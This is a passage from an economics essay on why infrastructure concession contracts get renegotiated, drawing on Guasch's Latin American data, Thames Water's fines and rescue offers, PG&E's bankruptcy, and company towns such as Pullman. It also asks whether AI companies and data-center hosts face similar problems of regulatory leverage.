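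Worldwide, governments and their partners canceled only 48 of the 2,485 private infrastructure projects agreed between 1990 and 2001. Guasch suspects the number is low because governments would rather make concessions to operators than admit failure, though many of the projects may simply have gone well.

Sometimes officials themselves want to reopen a contract. World Bank guidance warns that renegotiation lets governments get around spending controls and pass costs to later administrations. For example, a minister can ask a road operator to build an extra stretch now in exchange for a longer concession, without asking parliament for money.

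### Guasch's count of Latin American concessions

The concessions in Guasch's study date from the mid-1980s to 2000. His breakdown by country lists 942 concessions in 17 countries, 84 percent of them in Mexico, Brazil, Chile, Peru and Argentina. He counted a renegotiation when the parties substantially changed prices, investment plans, exclusive rights, guarantees, payments to the state, coverage targets, service standards or the length of the contract. He did not count scheduled price reviews or adjustments for inflation.

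| Sector | Concessions | Renegotiated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water and sanitation | 137 | 102 | 74% |
| Transport | 276 | 151 | 55% |
| Energy, mainly electricity | 256 | 25 | 10% |
| Telecommunications | 273 | 3 | 1% |
| **All** | **942** | **281** | **30%** |

Excluding telecommunications, where governments had mostly sold the companies outright, the share is 41.5 percent. Guasch attributes the low rates in energy and telecommunications partly to competition, because a government can usually find another supplier in those sectors, whereas a city has only one water network.

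Renegotiation came an average of 2.2 years after the award, with 1.6 years in water and 3.1 in transport. About 85 percent of the renegotiations took place within four years. The share of contracts renegotiated over their full life must be higher than 30 percent, because those signed in the late 1990s were only a few years old when the count ended.

Operators made 61 percent of the requests, governments made 26 percent, and the two made the rest together. The results mostly favored the operators.

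| Term | Changed in the operator's favor | Changed against the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of investment | Delayed in 69% | Brought forward in 18% |
| Prices to customers | Raised in 62% | Lowered in 19% |
| Annual fee paid to the government | Cut in 31% | Raised in 17% |

In 62 percent of the renegotiated contracts, the operator also got its total investment obligation reduced. In 59 percent it won the right to pass more of its costs to customers automatically, and in 38 percent it got a longer contract.

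These figures compare the new terms with the old ones, so they do not show how often the public would have been better off if the government had refused. Operators collect local currency but often borrow in dollars, so after a sharp devaluation a higher price may be the only way to keep the service running. Guasch thinks some renegotiation is desirable, but that he found more of it than bad luck and gaps in the contracts can explain.

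### Contract features that go with lasting terms

Some kinds of contract held up much better than others.

| Choice made when awarding the concession | Lower rate of renegotiation | Higher rate of renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Already in place: 17% | None: 61% |
| Where the rules are written | In a law: 17% | Only in the contract: 40% |
| How the winner is chosen | Highest payment to the state: 11% | Lowest price to customers: 60% |
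| What the operator must deliver | Results, such as service quality: 18% | A set amount of investment: 70% |
| How prices are set | To give a fixed return: 13% | Under a price cap: 42% |
| How the contract is awarded | Direct negotiation: 8% | Competitive bidding: 46% |

Rules set by decree fall between those in laws and contracts, at 28 percent. Several of the differences have plausible explanations. A regulator can check an operator's claim that its costs have risen. A new mayor can ignore his predecessor's contract more easily than a national law. A company that wins by paying the state a large sum loses that money if it leaves, while one that wins by promising low prices has no such payment to lose. The payment is a sunk investment that makes the company's threat to leave less believable.

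When a contract requires a company to spend a set amount, this can lead to arguments over what counts. Guasch reports that companies often want to include severance pay for workers they dismiss. Under a price cap, the operator absorbs any rise in costs, so after a cost shock it soon goes back to the government to renegotiate.

The mix of sectors accounts for most of the gap between auctioned and negotiated contracts in the last row of the table, so that row is weak evidence that governments should avoid auctions. Of the 184 directly negotiated contracts outside telecommunications, 143 were in energy, where renegotiation was rare. If the method of award made no difference within a sector, the mix of sectors alone would have produced renegotiation rates of about 51 percent for auctioned contracts and 20 percent for negotiated ones.

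Guasch suggests that some companies negotiating without rivals get such generous terms at the start that they have no reason to ask for more. One power contract in the Dominican Republic obliged the government to pay $3.2 million a month even if the company delivered no electricity. Such a deal may last, but it is bad for the government from the start. Guasch recommends auctions in nearly all cases, and cites research that found competitive bidding lowered costs by more than 20 percent compared with direct awards.

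The other rows need similar caution. A country that sets up a regulator before it sells concessions probably has more capable officials and courts too, and these, rather than the regulator, may protect its contracts. The parties also choose clauses with the risks in mind. If a government guarantees a minimum income mainly to attract bidders for risky roads, contracts with guarantees will be renegotiated more often even if the guarantees do no harm. Guasch still found that a regulator lowered the chance of renegotiation by 20 to 40 percentage points after adjusting for features such as the sector, corruption and economic shocks, but he could adjust only for what he measured.

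### Which side reopens the contract

Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2002), in *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America*, tried to separate the effect of a contract clause from the reasons for choosing it. They studied 307 transport and water concessions in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico, of which 162 had been reopened by 2000. They predicted each contract's clauses from its sector and the quality of the country's institutions, then tested whether the predicted clauses were associated with companies' requests to renegotiate.

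Price caps still made such requests more likely, and so did income guarantees, even though these are meant to protect companies from the shocks that lead to requests. Competitive bidding made them less likely, which is another reason to distrust the raw comparison of 46 percent with 8 percent. The effect of a regulator was clear in the simpler tests but became statistically uncertain in three of the five corrected ones. The paper suggests that regulators work partly by getting better clauses into the contract, so a test that allows for the clauses hides some of their effect. It also acknowledges a weakness in its method, which is that corruption and the other factors used to predict clauses may also cause renegotiation directly.

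Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2006), in *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, applied a better version of the method to requests from governments. They predicted each clause from how common it was in other countries at the time, because corruption in Brazil, for instance, is unlikely to explain why Chile used price caps. Having a regulator again made renegotiation less likely, though the effect was about half as large as for requests from companies. Regulators mattered most in the more corrupt countries.

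Governments tended to reopen contracts after elections. In the 2006 study, 79 percent of their requests to renegotiate came between the first and second national elections in a concession's life, while companies' requests were spread much more evenly. In the Brazilian city of Limeira, a mayor refused price increases that the contract made automatic, arguing that the previous administration had signed an unfair deal. The evidence on elections is thinner than the percentage suggests, because all but one of the 94 government requests came from Brazil and Mexico. Requests peaked there in 1999 and 1995 respectively, when each country was in a currency crisis soon after a national election. The study controlled for economic growth, but two such episodes cannot separate the effects of elections from those of the crises very well.

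These papers also cast doubt on the finding that operators ask for renegotiation more often than governments do. In the 307 concessions, governments made 94 requests, companies made 53, and the two made 15 jointly. If each renegotiated contract counts once, the book's 26 percent implies only about 73 government requests among all 281 renegotiated contracts, fewer than the papers found in a smaller sample, so the two sets of figures cannot rest on the same classification. The 2002 paper calls the distinction between government and operator requests somewhat uncertain, because a government may ask for changes only after the operator has performed badly. The new terms are a better guide to which side had more bargaining power than who made the request.

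### What later studies found

More recent counts confirm that renegotiation is common but disagree about who benefits. *The Renegotiation of PPP Contracts* (Guasch, Benitez and colleagues, 2014) updated the Latin American figures for public-private partnerships (PPPs), a category that includes concessions. It put the overall renegotiation rate at 68 percent, with 87 percent in water, 78 percent in transport and 41 percent in electricity. Older contracts have had more time to change, but that cannot fully explain these rates, because the average time to renegotiation fell to one year.

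Renegotiation is also common outside Latin America. *Contract Renegotiation of Transport PPP Projects* (Guasch, Benitez and colleagues, 2014) lists renegotiation rates of 40 percent for American highways, 50 percent for French highways and 55 percent for British partnerships of all kinds. *Renegotiating public-private partnerships* examines 254 renegotiations of 35 contracts in Portugal since 1995, or about seven per contract. The Cato Institute's *Public-Private Partnerships* concludes from how often contracts are renegotiated that renegotiation is the predictable result of the parties' incentives.

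The Global Infrastructure Hub, set up by the G20, studied projects worldwide whose financing was agreed between 2005 and 2015. Of the 146 projects with usable data, 48 (33 percent) had been renegotiated. This understates the lifetime rate, since the share reached 45 percent by the tenth year. Companies and governments started the talks equally often. Prices rose in 13 cases and fell in 10, a much more even split than the 62 percent and 19 percent that Guasch found. The sample is small, and several of the cases resulted from a single decision by Brazil in 2012 to change electricity prices.

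The most common cause in that study was higher costs, which can result from a low bid or from bad luck. Gifford, Bolaños and colleagues (2024), in *What triggers public-private partnership (PPP) renegotiations in the United States?*, examined six highway projects and found that economic shocks, complexity and inexperienced institutions were the most convincing triggers. Six projects cannot show how often companies bid low on purpose, but they are a reminder that many renegotiations can be explained without deliberate low bids.

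### Making a low bid unprofitable

A government can change the incentives before the auction by requiring a performance bond, which is money the winner forfeits if it walks away. In the earlier example, the city would accept up to $110 million because replacing the operator would cost it $180 million. If it could collect a $90 million bond, its net cost would fall to $90 million, or $5 million a year, and it would accept no more than $105 million. That price would only cover the company's costs, so it would never recover the $20 million it lost in the first two years. A company that expects this has no reason to bid $95 million.

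Guasch and colleagues suggest a bond of at least 15 percent of the investment. They also suggest that governments publish every request to renegotiate and require that any change leave the company no better off overall than under its winning bid. Guasch had earlier proposed charging companies a large fee for each request, refundable if the request proved justified.

Other rules limit when and how the parties can reopen a contract. Peru, Chile, Colombia and Mexico passed new laws of this kind between 2008 and 2012. Guasch and colleagues describe rules that bar renegotiation for at least the first three years, when a low bidder most needs relief, and forbid changes that shift risks from one side to the other. But a legislature can amend the law, and Guasch and colleagues describe the success of the reforms so far as mixed.

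Governments can reduce renegotiation of road concessions by letting their length vary with traffic. Bidders compete on the present value of the total revenue they require, and the concession ends when the operator has collected that amount. If traffic is lower than expected, the contract runs longer, so the operator has little to renegotiate. This arrangement suits services whose quality has little effect on demand, but lenders dislike not knowing when the concession will end.

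Companies need protection from governments too, or they will charge more to cover political risk. Guasch recommends that contracts require a government to pay compensation if it changes the terms without the company's agreement. He also advises spreading the company's payment to the state over the life of the contract. A newly elected mayor then receives part of the money and has less reason to attack his predecessor's deal.

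### Promises that AI companies make to win a site or a contract

When xAI paused its wastewater recycling plant in Memphis to concentrate on a data center, the city saw the most common result in Guasch's data, a delay in promised investment. Residents reasonably asked for a written commitment to resume, but signed contracts did not prevent delays in Latin America. The wording of a promise also matters, because a city can more easily check whether a plant cleans 13 million gallons a day by a certain date than whether a company has spent $80 million on it.

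The Latin American rates are not a forecast for AI companies, because they come from long contracts in countries with volatile currencies and, often, no regulator. A government granting a concession also gets to choose among companies, whereas a company looking for a data center site often has several towns to choose from. The town may grant its permits and tax breaks before the company's promises fall due.

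An AI company also does not depend on prices that the town controls, so it cannot ask for higher ones and has no promised return to cite. The electric utility that serves it can ask for higher prices. In Louisiana, Entergy backed away from its assurance that customers would not pay for a data center's power infrastructure, which is closer to the concession cases than anything an AI developer has done.

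Sales of AI models to governments resemble telecommunications more than water, because several companies offer a similar product. This competition should discourage the supplier from reopening a deal, but it does not restrain the buyer. The Pentagon demanded new terms from Anthropic within months of signing their agreement.

A performance bond would need to be larger for an AI company than for a water operator. For a water concession, 15 percent of the investment is a large sum because the concession is the operator's whole business in that city. For the Memphis plant, 15 percent would be $12 million. Cleanview estimates that a 1,000-megawatt AI data center brings in that much in less than half a day. If pausing the plant let xAI finish its data center even a day or two sooner, forfeiting the bond could have been worth it. A city in that position would do better to withhold something the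 company needs later, such as permission to expand the data center, until the plant is finished.

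## When a penalty could bankrupt the supplier

A $12 million bond is too small to hold xAI to a promise, but a penalty large enough to change the behavior of a water company deep in debt may be more than the company can pay. Its customers would still need water if it failed, so the regulator lowers the penalty, and the company's owners and lenders learn to expect this. Unlike the American railroads in 2015, the company does not even have to threaten to stop service.

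Suppose a water company can save £300 million by neglecting its sewage works, and the regulator has an even chance of catching it. A fine of £700 million would deter the company, because the expected cost of £350 million exceeds the saving. But the company's assets are worth only £400 million more than its debts, so the fine would bankrupt it. A regulator worried about the water supply might settle for £350 million. The expected cost would then be £175 million, which is less than the company saves by neglecting the works.

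Even if the regulator refused to settle, the shareholders would still gain from neglect, because they can lose no more than their £400 million, an expected loss of £200 million. The other £300 million would have to come from the lenders. They will charge more or insist on repairs if they expect to bear that loss, but have no reason to if they expect the regulator to relent. The regulator therefore needs a believable way to let the company fail at its lenders' expense.

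The economist János Kornai, writing about state-owned firms in socialist economies, called a firm's expectation that the state will cover its losses a "soft budget constraint." Yossi Spiegel and Daniel Spulber showed in a 1994 model that a regulated utility may borrow more than it otherwise would, because a regulator who wants to avoid a bankruptcy will then let it charge higher prices.

### Thames Water's fines

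Thames Water serves 16 million people in London and southern England and owes about £20 billion. The Guardian's *Thames Water creditors ask for up to 15 years' leniency* (2025) reports that its owners built up huge debts over two decades, and that critics accuse them of paying out dividends while investing too little. On May 28, 2025, Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, fined Thames £104.5 million for failures in its wastewater business and £18.2 million over dividend payments. The £122.7 million total was a record, but it was only about 0.6 percent of the company's debt.

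Thames Water should have paid its penalty by August 20 (Katz, 2025, *Letter from Lord Katz to Baroness Blower*). Instead it applied for a payment plan, and Ofwat agreed to take a fifth of the penalty by the end of September. The rest is due 30 days after a restructuring, 30 days after the company leaves special administration, or on March 31, 2030, whichever comes first (Thames Water, 2025, *Investigations update*). The campaign group River Action called the plan a "sweetheart deal" (The Independent, *Thames Water agrees new £122m fine payment plan*).

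Ofwat did not reduce the fine, but it let Thames pay £98 million of it in March 2030 instead of August 2025. Thames was paying about 9.7 percent on an emergency loan, according to City AM's *Thames Water could dodge fines under controversial new Ofwat deal*. At that rate, the delay would save the company about £34 million in today's money, more than a quarter of the whole fine, if Ofwat charges no interest. Ofwat's head of enforcement said the plan held Thames to account but "also recognises the ongoing equity raise," as quoted in City AM's *Thames Water agrees payment plan with Ofwat for historic fine*.

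### What the creditors asked for

Thames expected to pay far more, about £1 billion in fines and levies by 2030, according to Lovell (2025) in *Briefing*. The emergency loan had put the senior creditors in effective control of the company. When the investment firm KKR dropped out of a rescue in June 2025, the creditors offered to invest instead if regulators eased the fines and performance targets. They argued that pollution, customer service and the state of the pipes were likely to worsen without leniency. Steve Reed, then environment secretary, replied that Thames should face "the same consequences as any other water company" (Speare-Cole, 2025, *Government will not be lenient with Thames Water creditors, suggests Reed*).

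In October 2025 the creditors, now organized as London & Valley Water, agreed to pay the outstanding fines. They also said Thames would not fully comply with its legal and environmental obligations until 2035 to 2040 at the earliest. In March 2026 they proposed that Ofwat exempt the company until 2030 from the financial penalties and rewards attached to its performance targets, according to Thames Water's *Recapitalisation Update*.

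In May 2026 City AM, citing the Financial Times, reported that Ofwat planned to accept undertakings from Thames Water in place of new fines until 2030. An undertaking is a formal promise to fix the cause of a breach. The money would go into repairs instead of to the Treasury. Thames would still have faced fines from the Environment Agency, a separate regulator.

On June 16, Reed's successor, Emma Reynolds, objected in Defra's *Environment Secretary of State's letter to Ofwat* (2026) to "switching off parts of the penalty regime," lower performance standards, and the plan to defer some investments by up to a decade. She feared that customers would bear the cost.

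| Offer | New equity | Senior debt written off | Terms on penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2025 | £3 billion | 20% | Leniency, including on outstanding fines |
| October 2025 | £3.15 billion | 25% | Pay outstanding fines; leniency on later ones |
| March 2026 | £3.35 billion | 30% | Pay outstanding fines; no performance penalties until 2030 |
| December 2026 | £3.5 billion | 40% | Pay outstanding fines; set aside about £1.4 billion for fines and redress; golden share |

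The creditors doubled the write-off over 18 months while Ofwat and successive ministers kept refusing their terms. The refusals probably helped, though the creditors may also have concluded that the company could support less debt than they had hoped.

### The offer of December 1, 2026

The latest offer would write off £6.4 billion of senior debt and about £1 billion of junior debt, and bring in more than £10 billion of new capital. The owners would take no dividend before April 2035 unless the company returned to the stock market first (Wraight, 2026, *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat*). A golden share held by the government would let ministers veto changes of control and enforce the new owners' binding promises (The News International, 2026, *Thames Water creditors pitch $4.58bn equity as final rescue bid*). The creditors first offered the share in July, when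 Andy Burnham, who favored more public control of utilities, became prime minister.

The creditors would also set aside about £1.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Lenders Propose £10 Billion Package to Avert Thames Water Nationalization* (2026) describes this as a reserve for future fines, while The News International calls it a fund for the environment and customer compensation. In the March version, the creditors made a similar commitment in return for the exemption from performance penalties. If they lose the money however Thames behaves, it is an advance payment and deters nothing. If they get back any unspent money, each new fine still costs them money. We Own It, which campaigns for public ownership, argues in *Our response to Defra's letter* that such deals let water companies "buy their way out of fines."

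The offer is not binding. Thames's board recommended it to Ofwat, which had made no decision as of early December. If Ofwat favors the plan, it must consult the public, and a court must approve the restructuring. Thames is separately asking its creditors for more time to repay debts due in March 2027. If a court allows the creditors' meetings, the creditors will vote on December 17, and Thames will return to court for approval on January 13.

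### How special administration works

British law has a procedure for letting a water company fail without stopping the water:

1. The environment secretary, or Ofwat with her consent, applies to the High Court, according to Mortimer (2026), in *Zack Polanski Attacks Labour’s Water Industry Links*.
2. The court must find that the company cannot pay its debts or is likely to become unable to, or that it has breached its duties so seriously that it should not keep its license.
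3. The court appoints an administrator to run the company. The legal purpose of the order is to keep water and sewerage services going, as Defra (2024) explains.
4. The government can lend the company money. It gets this back before any creditor is paid.
5. The administrator sells the business to a new owner. If the case began with insolvency, the administrator can instead restructure the debts and keep the company intact.
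6. If the proceeds do not repay the government, the minister can change water companies' licenses to recover the shortfall, which would probably raise customers' bills.

Special administration should restore the regulator's threat because it removes most of the loss from interrupted service. If a fine bankrupts the company, the pipes change owners but the same staff keep running them. The creditors, however, have a lot to lose. In February 2025 the High Court found that Thames Water's junior creditors would recover nothing in special administration, according to Clifford Chance's *English court approves Thames Water's interim restructuring plan* (2025). The economist Dieter Helm thinks the senior creditors fear it too, because competing bids would show how little the company is worth (*Nationalising water*).

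### What it would cost

City AM's *Burnham shelves Thames Water administration plans over costs* reports that the advisory firm Teneo put the cost of 18 months of special administration at £4.1 billion in 2024, and that Thames has said it could cost the government more than £2 billion. The government would have to put this money in but should get most or all of it back. Even Thames's chairman, Sir Adrian Montague, who opposes special administration, told MPs that the final cost to the state would probably be zero. Helm thinks the Treasury would almost certainly recover its money, because it is repaid first and customers must keep paying their bills.

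If the government borrowed the whole £4.1 billion at 5 percent for 18 months and recovered only the principal, it would lose about £300 million, or £19 per customer. The energy supplier Bulb entered special administration in 2021. Lovell writes that this took around £3 billion of public money, all of which the government recovered. But the government sold Bulb to a healthy competitor within about a year. Thames has a failing sewage network, and Montague warned that an administrator would have to repeat much of the work already done on its debts.

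### Why the government has not used it

Burnham had considered special administration, but City AM reported in August 2026 that he had shelved the plan because of its cost and legal risk. He did not rule it out, and officials kept looking for a workable version. According to The Guardian, an earlier concern was that temporary control would lead MPs to demand permanent nationalization.

Officials also said the law did not yet allow administration, because Thames was still solvent and still providing a basic service. They worried that an administrator would have to seek the best return for creditors, making it expensive for the government to take ownership. Good Law Project (2026), a campaigning legal group, disputes both points in a letter to Ofwat. It argues that the administrator's first duty is to make sure the company performs its functions properly, and that getting a good price comes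 second.

The group's answer on solvency shows how a regulator's earlier leniency can weaken it later. Thames broke its license when it lost its investment-grade credit ratings, but in 2024 Ofwat accepted undertakings from the company instead of taking enforcement action. The group argues that Ofwat could end those undertakings and order Thames to restore its ratings. Thames would fail to do so, which would give the government grounds to apply for special administration. Only a court could settle whether this is right, but the argument does not depend on Thames running out of cash.

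The insolvency route does depend on that, so creditors largely control its timing. They can keep the company solvent by lending it a little more, as long as they would lose more in special administration. The interest on those loans adds to its debts, so waiting makes an eventual rescue harder.

The threat of special administration probably had some effect, even though the government never carried it out. Bloomberg's *UK Lines Up Thames Water Administrator in Case of Collapse* (2025) reported that the government hired the consultancy FTI in August 2025 to prepare for it, and the creditors improved their offer two months later. But they improved it again after Burnham shelved the plan, so Ofwat's ability to reject a deal may have mattered as much. The new environment secretary, Angela Eagle, had also said in September that "the status quo is not an option," according to PoliticsHome's *'Status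 Quo Not An Option'* (2026).

### Whether Thames should get leniency

The case for leniency is that a company that has spent its money on fines cannot fix its pipes. Some of the overloaded sewage works will take years to rebuild, and fining the company for them every year would not speed up construction. Investors will also offer less for the company if they expect to pay £1 billion for the previous owners' neglect. That £1 billion is about 8 percent of the £12.7 billion that the December plan would invest by 2030.

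But creditors can absorb the fines by accepting a larger loss on their loans. Between May 2025 and December 2026 they raised the write-off on senior debt from £3.2 billion to £6.4 billion. At the 5.3 percent interest that the remaining debt would carry, the extra write-off saves Thames about £170 million a year, or £850 million over five years. That would cover most of the £1 billion in expected fines and levies. The creditors' original claim that Thames could not be rescued without leniency therefore looks exaggerated.

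Helm adds that other potential bidders had been willing to meet the environmental rules, but that Thames's board dealt only with KKR. He criticizes the creditors even though he opposes nationalization and wants a competitive sale through special administration. We Own It warns that leniency would also lead other water companies to ask for the same terms.

A regulator can also penalize owners without taking money out of the company. A ban on dividends until Thames complies, or a veto over its sale, costs investors money but leaves the company's cash available for repairs. The December offer includes versions of both. These measures work better than fines for a company that a fine could bankrupt, provided the government still enforces them when the owners ask for relief.

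### Pacific Gas and Electric

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies power to about 16 million people in northern and central California. California courts make utilities pay for property damage from fires that their equipment starts, even if they were not negligent. After the fires of 2017 and the Camp Fire of November 2018, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise, the company estimated that it might owe more than $30 billion. It filed for bankruptcy on January 29, 2019.

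The electricity stayed on, because American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while a court holds off its creditors. California worried that the power companies would have to pay much more to borrow, which would raise customers' bills and leave less money for safety work. The state had already passed a law in 2018 requiring regulators to work out how much PG&E could pay for the 2017 fires without harming its customers. The company could charge customers for anything above that.

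In July 2019 California passed Assembly Bill 1054, which created a fund of about $21 billion to pay future wildfire claims. Half would come from a charge on customers' bills and half from shareholders of the state's three large power companies. The law also made it easier for a company to keep money it drew from the fund. Previously a utility had to prove that it had acted prudently before it could pass fire costs to customers, and in 2017 regulators refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric pass on $379 million because it had not proved this. Under the new law, a company with a valid safety certificate is presumed to have acted prudently unless someone raises serious doubt. If it did act imprudently, the law generally caps what its shareholders must repay to the fund.

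In return, the state requires a company seeking a certificate to have an approved wildfire plan, a safety committee on its board, and executive pay that depends on safety. The three companies also had to spend $5 billion on fire prevention without earning shareholders a profit on it. If they would normally earn 10 percent on the half of such spending that shareholders finance, they gave up about $250 million a year at first.

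PG&E could use the fund only if it resolved its bankruptcy by June 30, 2020, under a plan that regulators found acceptable given its safety record. This deadline gave the state power over the company. Governor Gavin Newsom rejected PG&E's first proposal, and the company then agreed to replace much of its board and accept increasing oversight that could end with the loss of its license. The legislature also authorized a nonprofit company that could take over the network if PG&E lost its license, which gave the state an alternative to PG&E.

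Regulators still softened the penalty because of the bankruptcy. In May 2020 they set it at $2.14 billion for the fires of 2017 and 2018, but permanently suspended the $200 million fine, the only part PG&E would have paid to the state. Shareholders had to bear the remaining $1.94 billion, mostly by paying for safety work that customers would otherwise have funded. This resembles the undertakings that Ofwat considered for Thames, with the advantage that California fixed the amount and specified who would pay.

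The conditions were weaker in practice than on paper. California's state auditor reported in 2022 that officials had approved wildfire plans from companies that had not shown they were prioritizing their most dangerous lines. PG&E held a safety certificate in July 2021, when one of its lines started the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres. In 2025 the legislature agreed to add $18 billion to the fund after a fire in Southern California Edison's service area threatened to exhaust it. California obtained rules it could not easily have imposed otherwise, but it also showed the power companies that it would help again.

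### Whether any AI developer is in this position

An AI developer would be in Thames Water's position if a penalty could use up its money and the public had no quick substitute for its service. No large developer clearly meets both conditions in late 2026.

Several AI companies have plenty of money. The possible penalties at Southaven came to less than 0.01% of what SpaceX raised from investors in June. A November headline in The News International described share offerings by Anthropic and SpaceX as flooding the American stock market. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can also draw on large businesses that do not depend on selling AI models. Thames's shareholders, by contrast, had written the value of their stake down to zero.

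Spending commitments are the greater risk. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, nearly nine times its annual revenue at the time, which was running at a little over $20 billion. The commitments are not the same as debt, because OpenAI may be able to cut back or renegotiate some of them, but it would need very fast growth to meet them in full.

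For a company in that position, a delay could be more dangerous than a fine. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in the bank and must pay its computing suppliers $35 billion this year. It expects a new model to raise its revenue from $20 billion to $40 billion, which would leave it with $15 billion at the end of the year. A $1 billion fine would not threaten it. But if a regulator holds back the model for a year of safety tests and revenue stays at $20 billion, the company ends the year $5 billion short. The regulator would then face Ofwat's problem, even though the company chose the commitments that left it so exposed.

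The American government already supports the industry financially. The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group critical of the large AI companies, says a bailout has begun. It lists direct investment in AI companies, tax breaks for data centers, a planned program of financial support for data center projects, and a $1 billion loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will power Microsoft's data centers. The group defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, but most of these measures were meant to speed up construction, and the loan went to the owner of the nuclear plant, not to Microsoft.

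Direct investment may still weaken enforcement. Thames Water's creditors had reason to argue for smaller fines because they hoped to recover their loans. A government that lends to an AI developer or owns its shares has the same interest, since its penalties reduce the value of those loans or shares. A golden share avoids this problem because it gives the government control over certain decisions without a share of the profits.

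Officials have said they would not rescue a developer. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee the industry's borrowing, then withdrew the remark. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place. The AI Now Institute wants Congress to make a similar statement. But such promises are easier to make than to keep. Britain had a detailed legal procedure for letting Thames Water fail, and ministers still hesitated to use it.

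Sacks's point about competitors is better evidence, because it concerns what the public would lose. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, and most businesses could probably switch sooner. The state would have more trouble if the failing developer also supplied something few others can, as SpaceX does with rocket launches. A penalty for Grok's conduct that seriously weakened SpaceX would threaten those launches too, although the company's finances make this unlikely for now.

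The United States has no equivalent of special administration for AI developers, but ordinary bankruptcy could keep one operating, as it did PG&E. But PG&E's customers had to keep buying its electricity, while a developer's customers and researchers can leave within days, which would push the court toward a quick sale. The buyer would get the models but might not be bound by the previous owner's voluntary safety promises.

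## Towns and counties that rely on one company

A town that gets most of its taxes from one data center may need years to replace that taxpayer, whereas an AI developer's customers can switch to a rival within days. The town's officials have to weigh every new rule against the chance of losing the tax revenue. If the same firm also provides the jobs, the housing or the water, the town has even more to lose.

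Suppose a company pays $18 million of a town's $30 million yearly budget, and replacing it would take five years. If the company left, the town would lose $90 million over that time. A noise rule worth $4 million a year to residents is worth $20 million over the same five years, so officials should keep it only if they think the chance of the company leaving over it is below about 22 percent. If the company paid only $3 million a year, the town would lose $15 million, and officials could keep the rule even if they were certain the company would leave.

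A dominant company may not have to threaten anything to avoid regulation. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the political scientist Matthew Crenson compared two neighboring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, where several companies had plants, passed an air pollution ordinance in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had founded and still dominated, did not pass one until 1962. Crenson found little sign that U.S. Steel had fought an ordinance. People in Gary expected the company to object, and for years they hardly raised the subject. Two cities are a small sample, though his survey of 51 cities also found that pollution got less attention where industry had a reputation for power. If he is right, counting the rules that companies have defeated understates the effect of dependence, because some rules never reach a vote.

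When a company moves to another county in the same state, the first county loses all the taxes the company paid it, but the state loses almost none. A state government can therefore usually insist on rules that a town would drop to keep the company.

### Pullman, Illinois

In the early 1880s George Pullman's company, which made railway sleeping cars, built a town for its workers south of Chicago. It owned the houses, the shops and the church, and it sold residents water and gas. The economist Richard Ely, who described the town in *Harper's* in 1885, found people afraid to criticize the company openly and called the arrangement "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism."

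After the financial panic of 1893, the Pullman company cut wages by about a quarter but left rents in its company town unchanged. A federal commission later found those rents 20 to 25 percent higher than rents for similar homes nearby. Strikers also complained that the company charged $2.25 for the same amount of gas that cost 75 cents in neighboring Hyde Park.

A landlord who is also the employer can squeeze a household through both wages and rent. If a family earned $50 a month and paid $15 in rent, a 25 percent wage cut with no change in rent would reduce what it had left from $35 to $22.50, or by 36 percent.

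Pullman's workers struck in May 1894. Railway workers across the country supported them by refusing to handle trains with Pullman cars, and the federal government broke the boycott with a court injunction and troops. The company then rehired only workers who gave up their union.

The state of Illinois had more success. Its attorney general sued in 1894, arguing that the company's charter allowed it to make railway cars but not to own a town. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court agreed, calling such a town "incompatible with the theory and spirit of our institutions," and ordered the company to sell everything it did not need for manufacturing. It had sold most of the houses by 1907.

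The company could easily bear the order to sell the town. George Pullman had expected the town to return 6 percent a year, which it never did, and the company kept its valuable factory. The public also had little to lose, because tenants could stay in the same houses under new owners and Chicago had annexed the area in 1889. The judges sat in the state capital and did not rent from the company. But the order came four years after the strike, too late to help the people who had lost it.

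### Coal miners and banana workers who could leave

Coal companies built hundreds of towns in the Appalachian Mountains, where mines were often far from any settlement. In the early 1920s nearly four in five West Virginia miners lived in company houses, compared with fewer than one in ten in Illinois and Indiana. Companies paid many miners partly in scrip, which they could spend only at the company store, and songs and memoirs describe miners trapped by debt.

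The economic historian Price Fishback tested this picture against federal surveys and payroll records, most fully in *Soft Coal, Hard Choices* (1992). Company stores charged about as much as independent stores in the same district, or somewhat more. Scrip was usually an advance on wages, and most miners drew part of their pay in cash. Fishback argues that miners could move among hundreds of mines, so a company that overcharged at its store had to offer higher wages or lose workers.

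He also argues that renting protected miners. A house beside an isolated mine is worth little to anyone who does not work there, so a miner who had built his own would have lost most of its value by leaving, and the company could have used that to impose worse terms. A tenant could leave without that loss.

Workers in company housing were vulnerable during strikes, when companies evicted the strikers. Public officials mattered most then. In 1920, the mayor and police chief of Matewan, West Virginia, which had its own elected government, confronted detectives who came to evict union miners, and ten people died in the gunfight that followed. In nearby Logan County, the coal operators paid for the sheriff's deputies, who kept union organizers out. Miners in both places could leave for another mine, but this did not make the Logan sheriff independent of the operators who funded his office.

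Better evidence on what a dominant company does for a region comes from Costa Rica, where the United Fruit Company held a large land concession from 1899 to 1984. Esteban Méndez and Diana Van Patten studied it in *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development* (2022), where "monopsony" means a market with one dominant buyer, in this case of labor. They compared census households just inside the old concession boundary with households just outside it, a method called geographic regression discontinuity. They focused on a stretch of the boundary where the land on both sides was similar, so the main difference between neighbors was whether the company had run the area.

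In 1973, households on the company's side were 26 percent less likely to be poor. Over the next three decades only 63 percent of that gap closed, even though the company left during that time. Company documents suggest this was because managers struggled to attract and keep workers on remote plantations and so spent heavily on housing, schools and hospitals.

Méndez and Van Patten then used a model of how workers choose where to live to estimate that United Fruit raised overall welfare in Costa Rica by 2.9 percent, but would have lowered it by 6 percent if workers had been half as mobile. The comparison across the boundary is strong evidence that the area gained, but the national figures depend on the model's assumptions.

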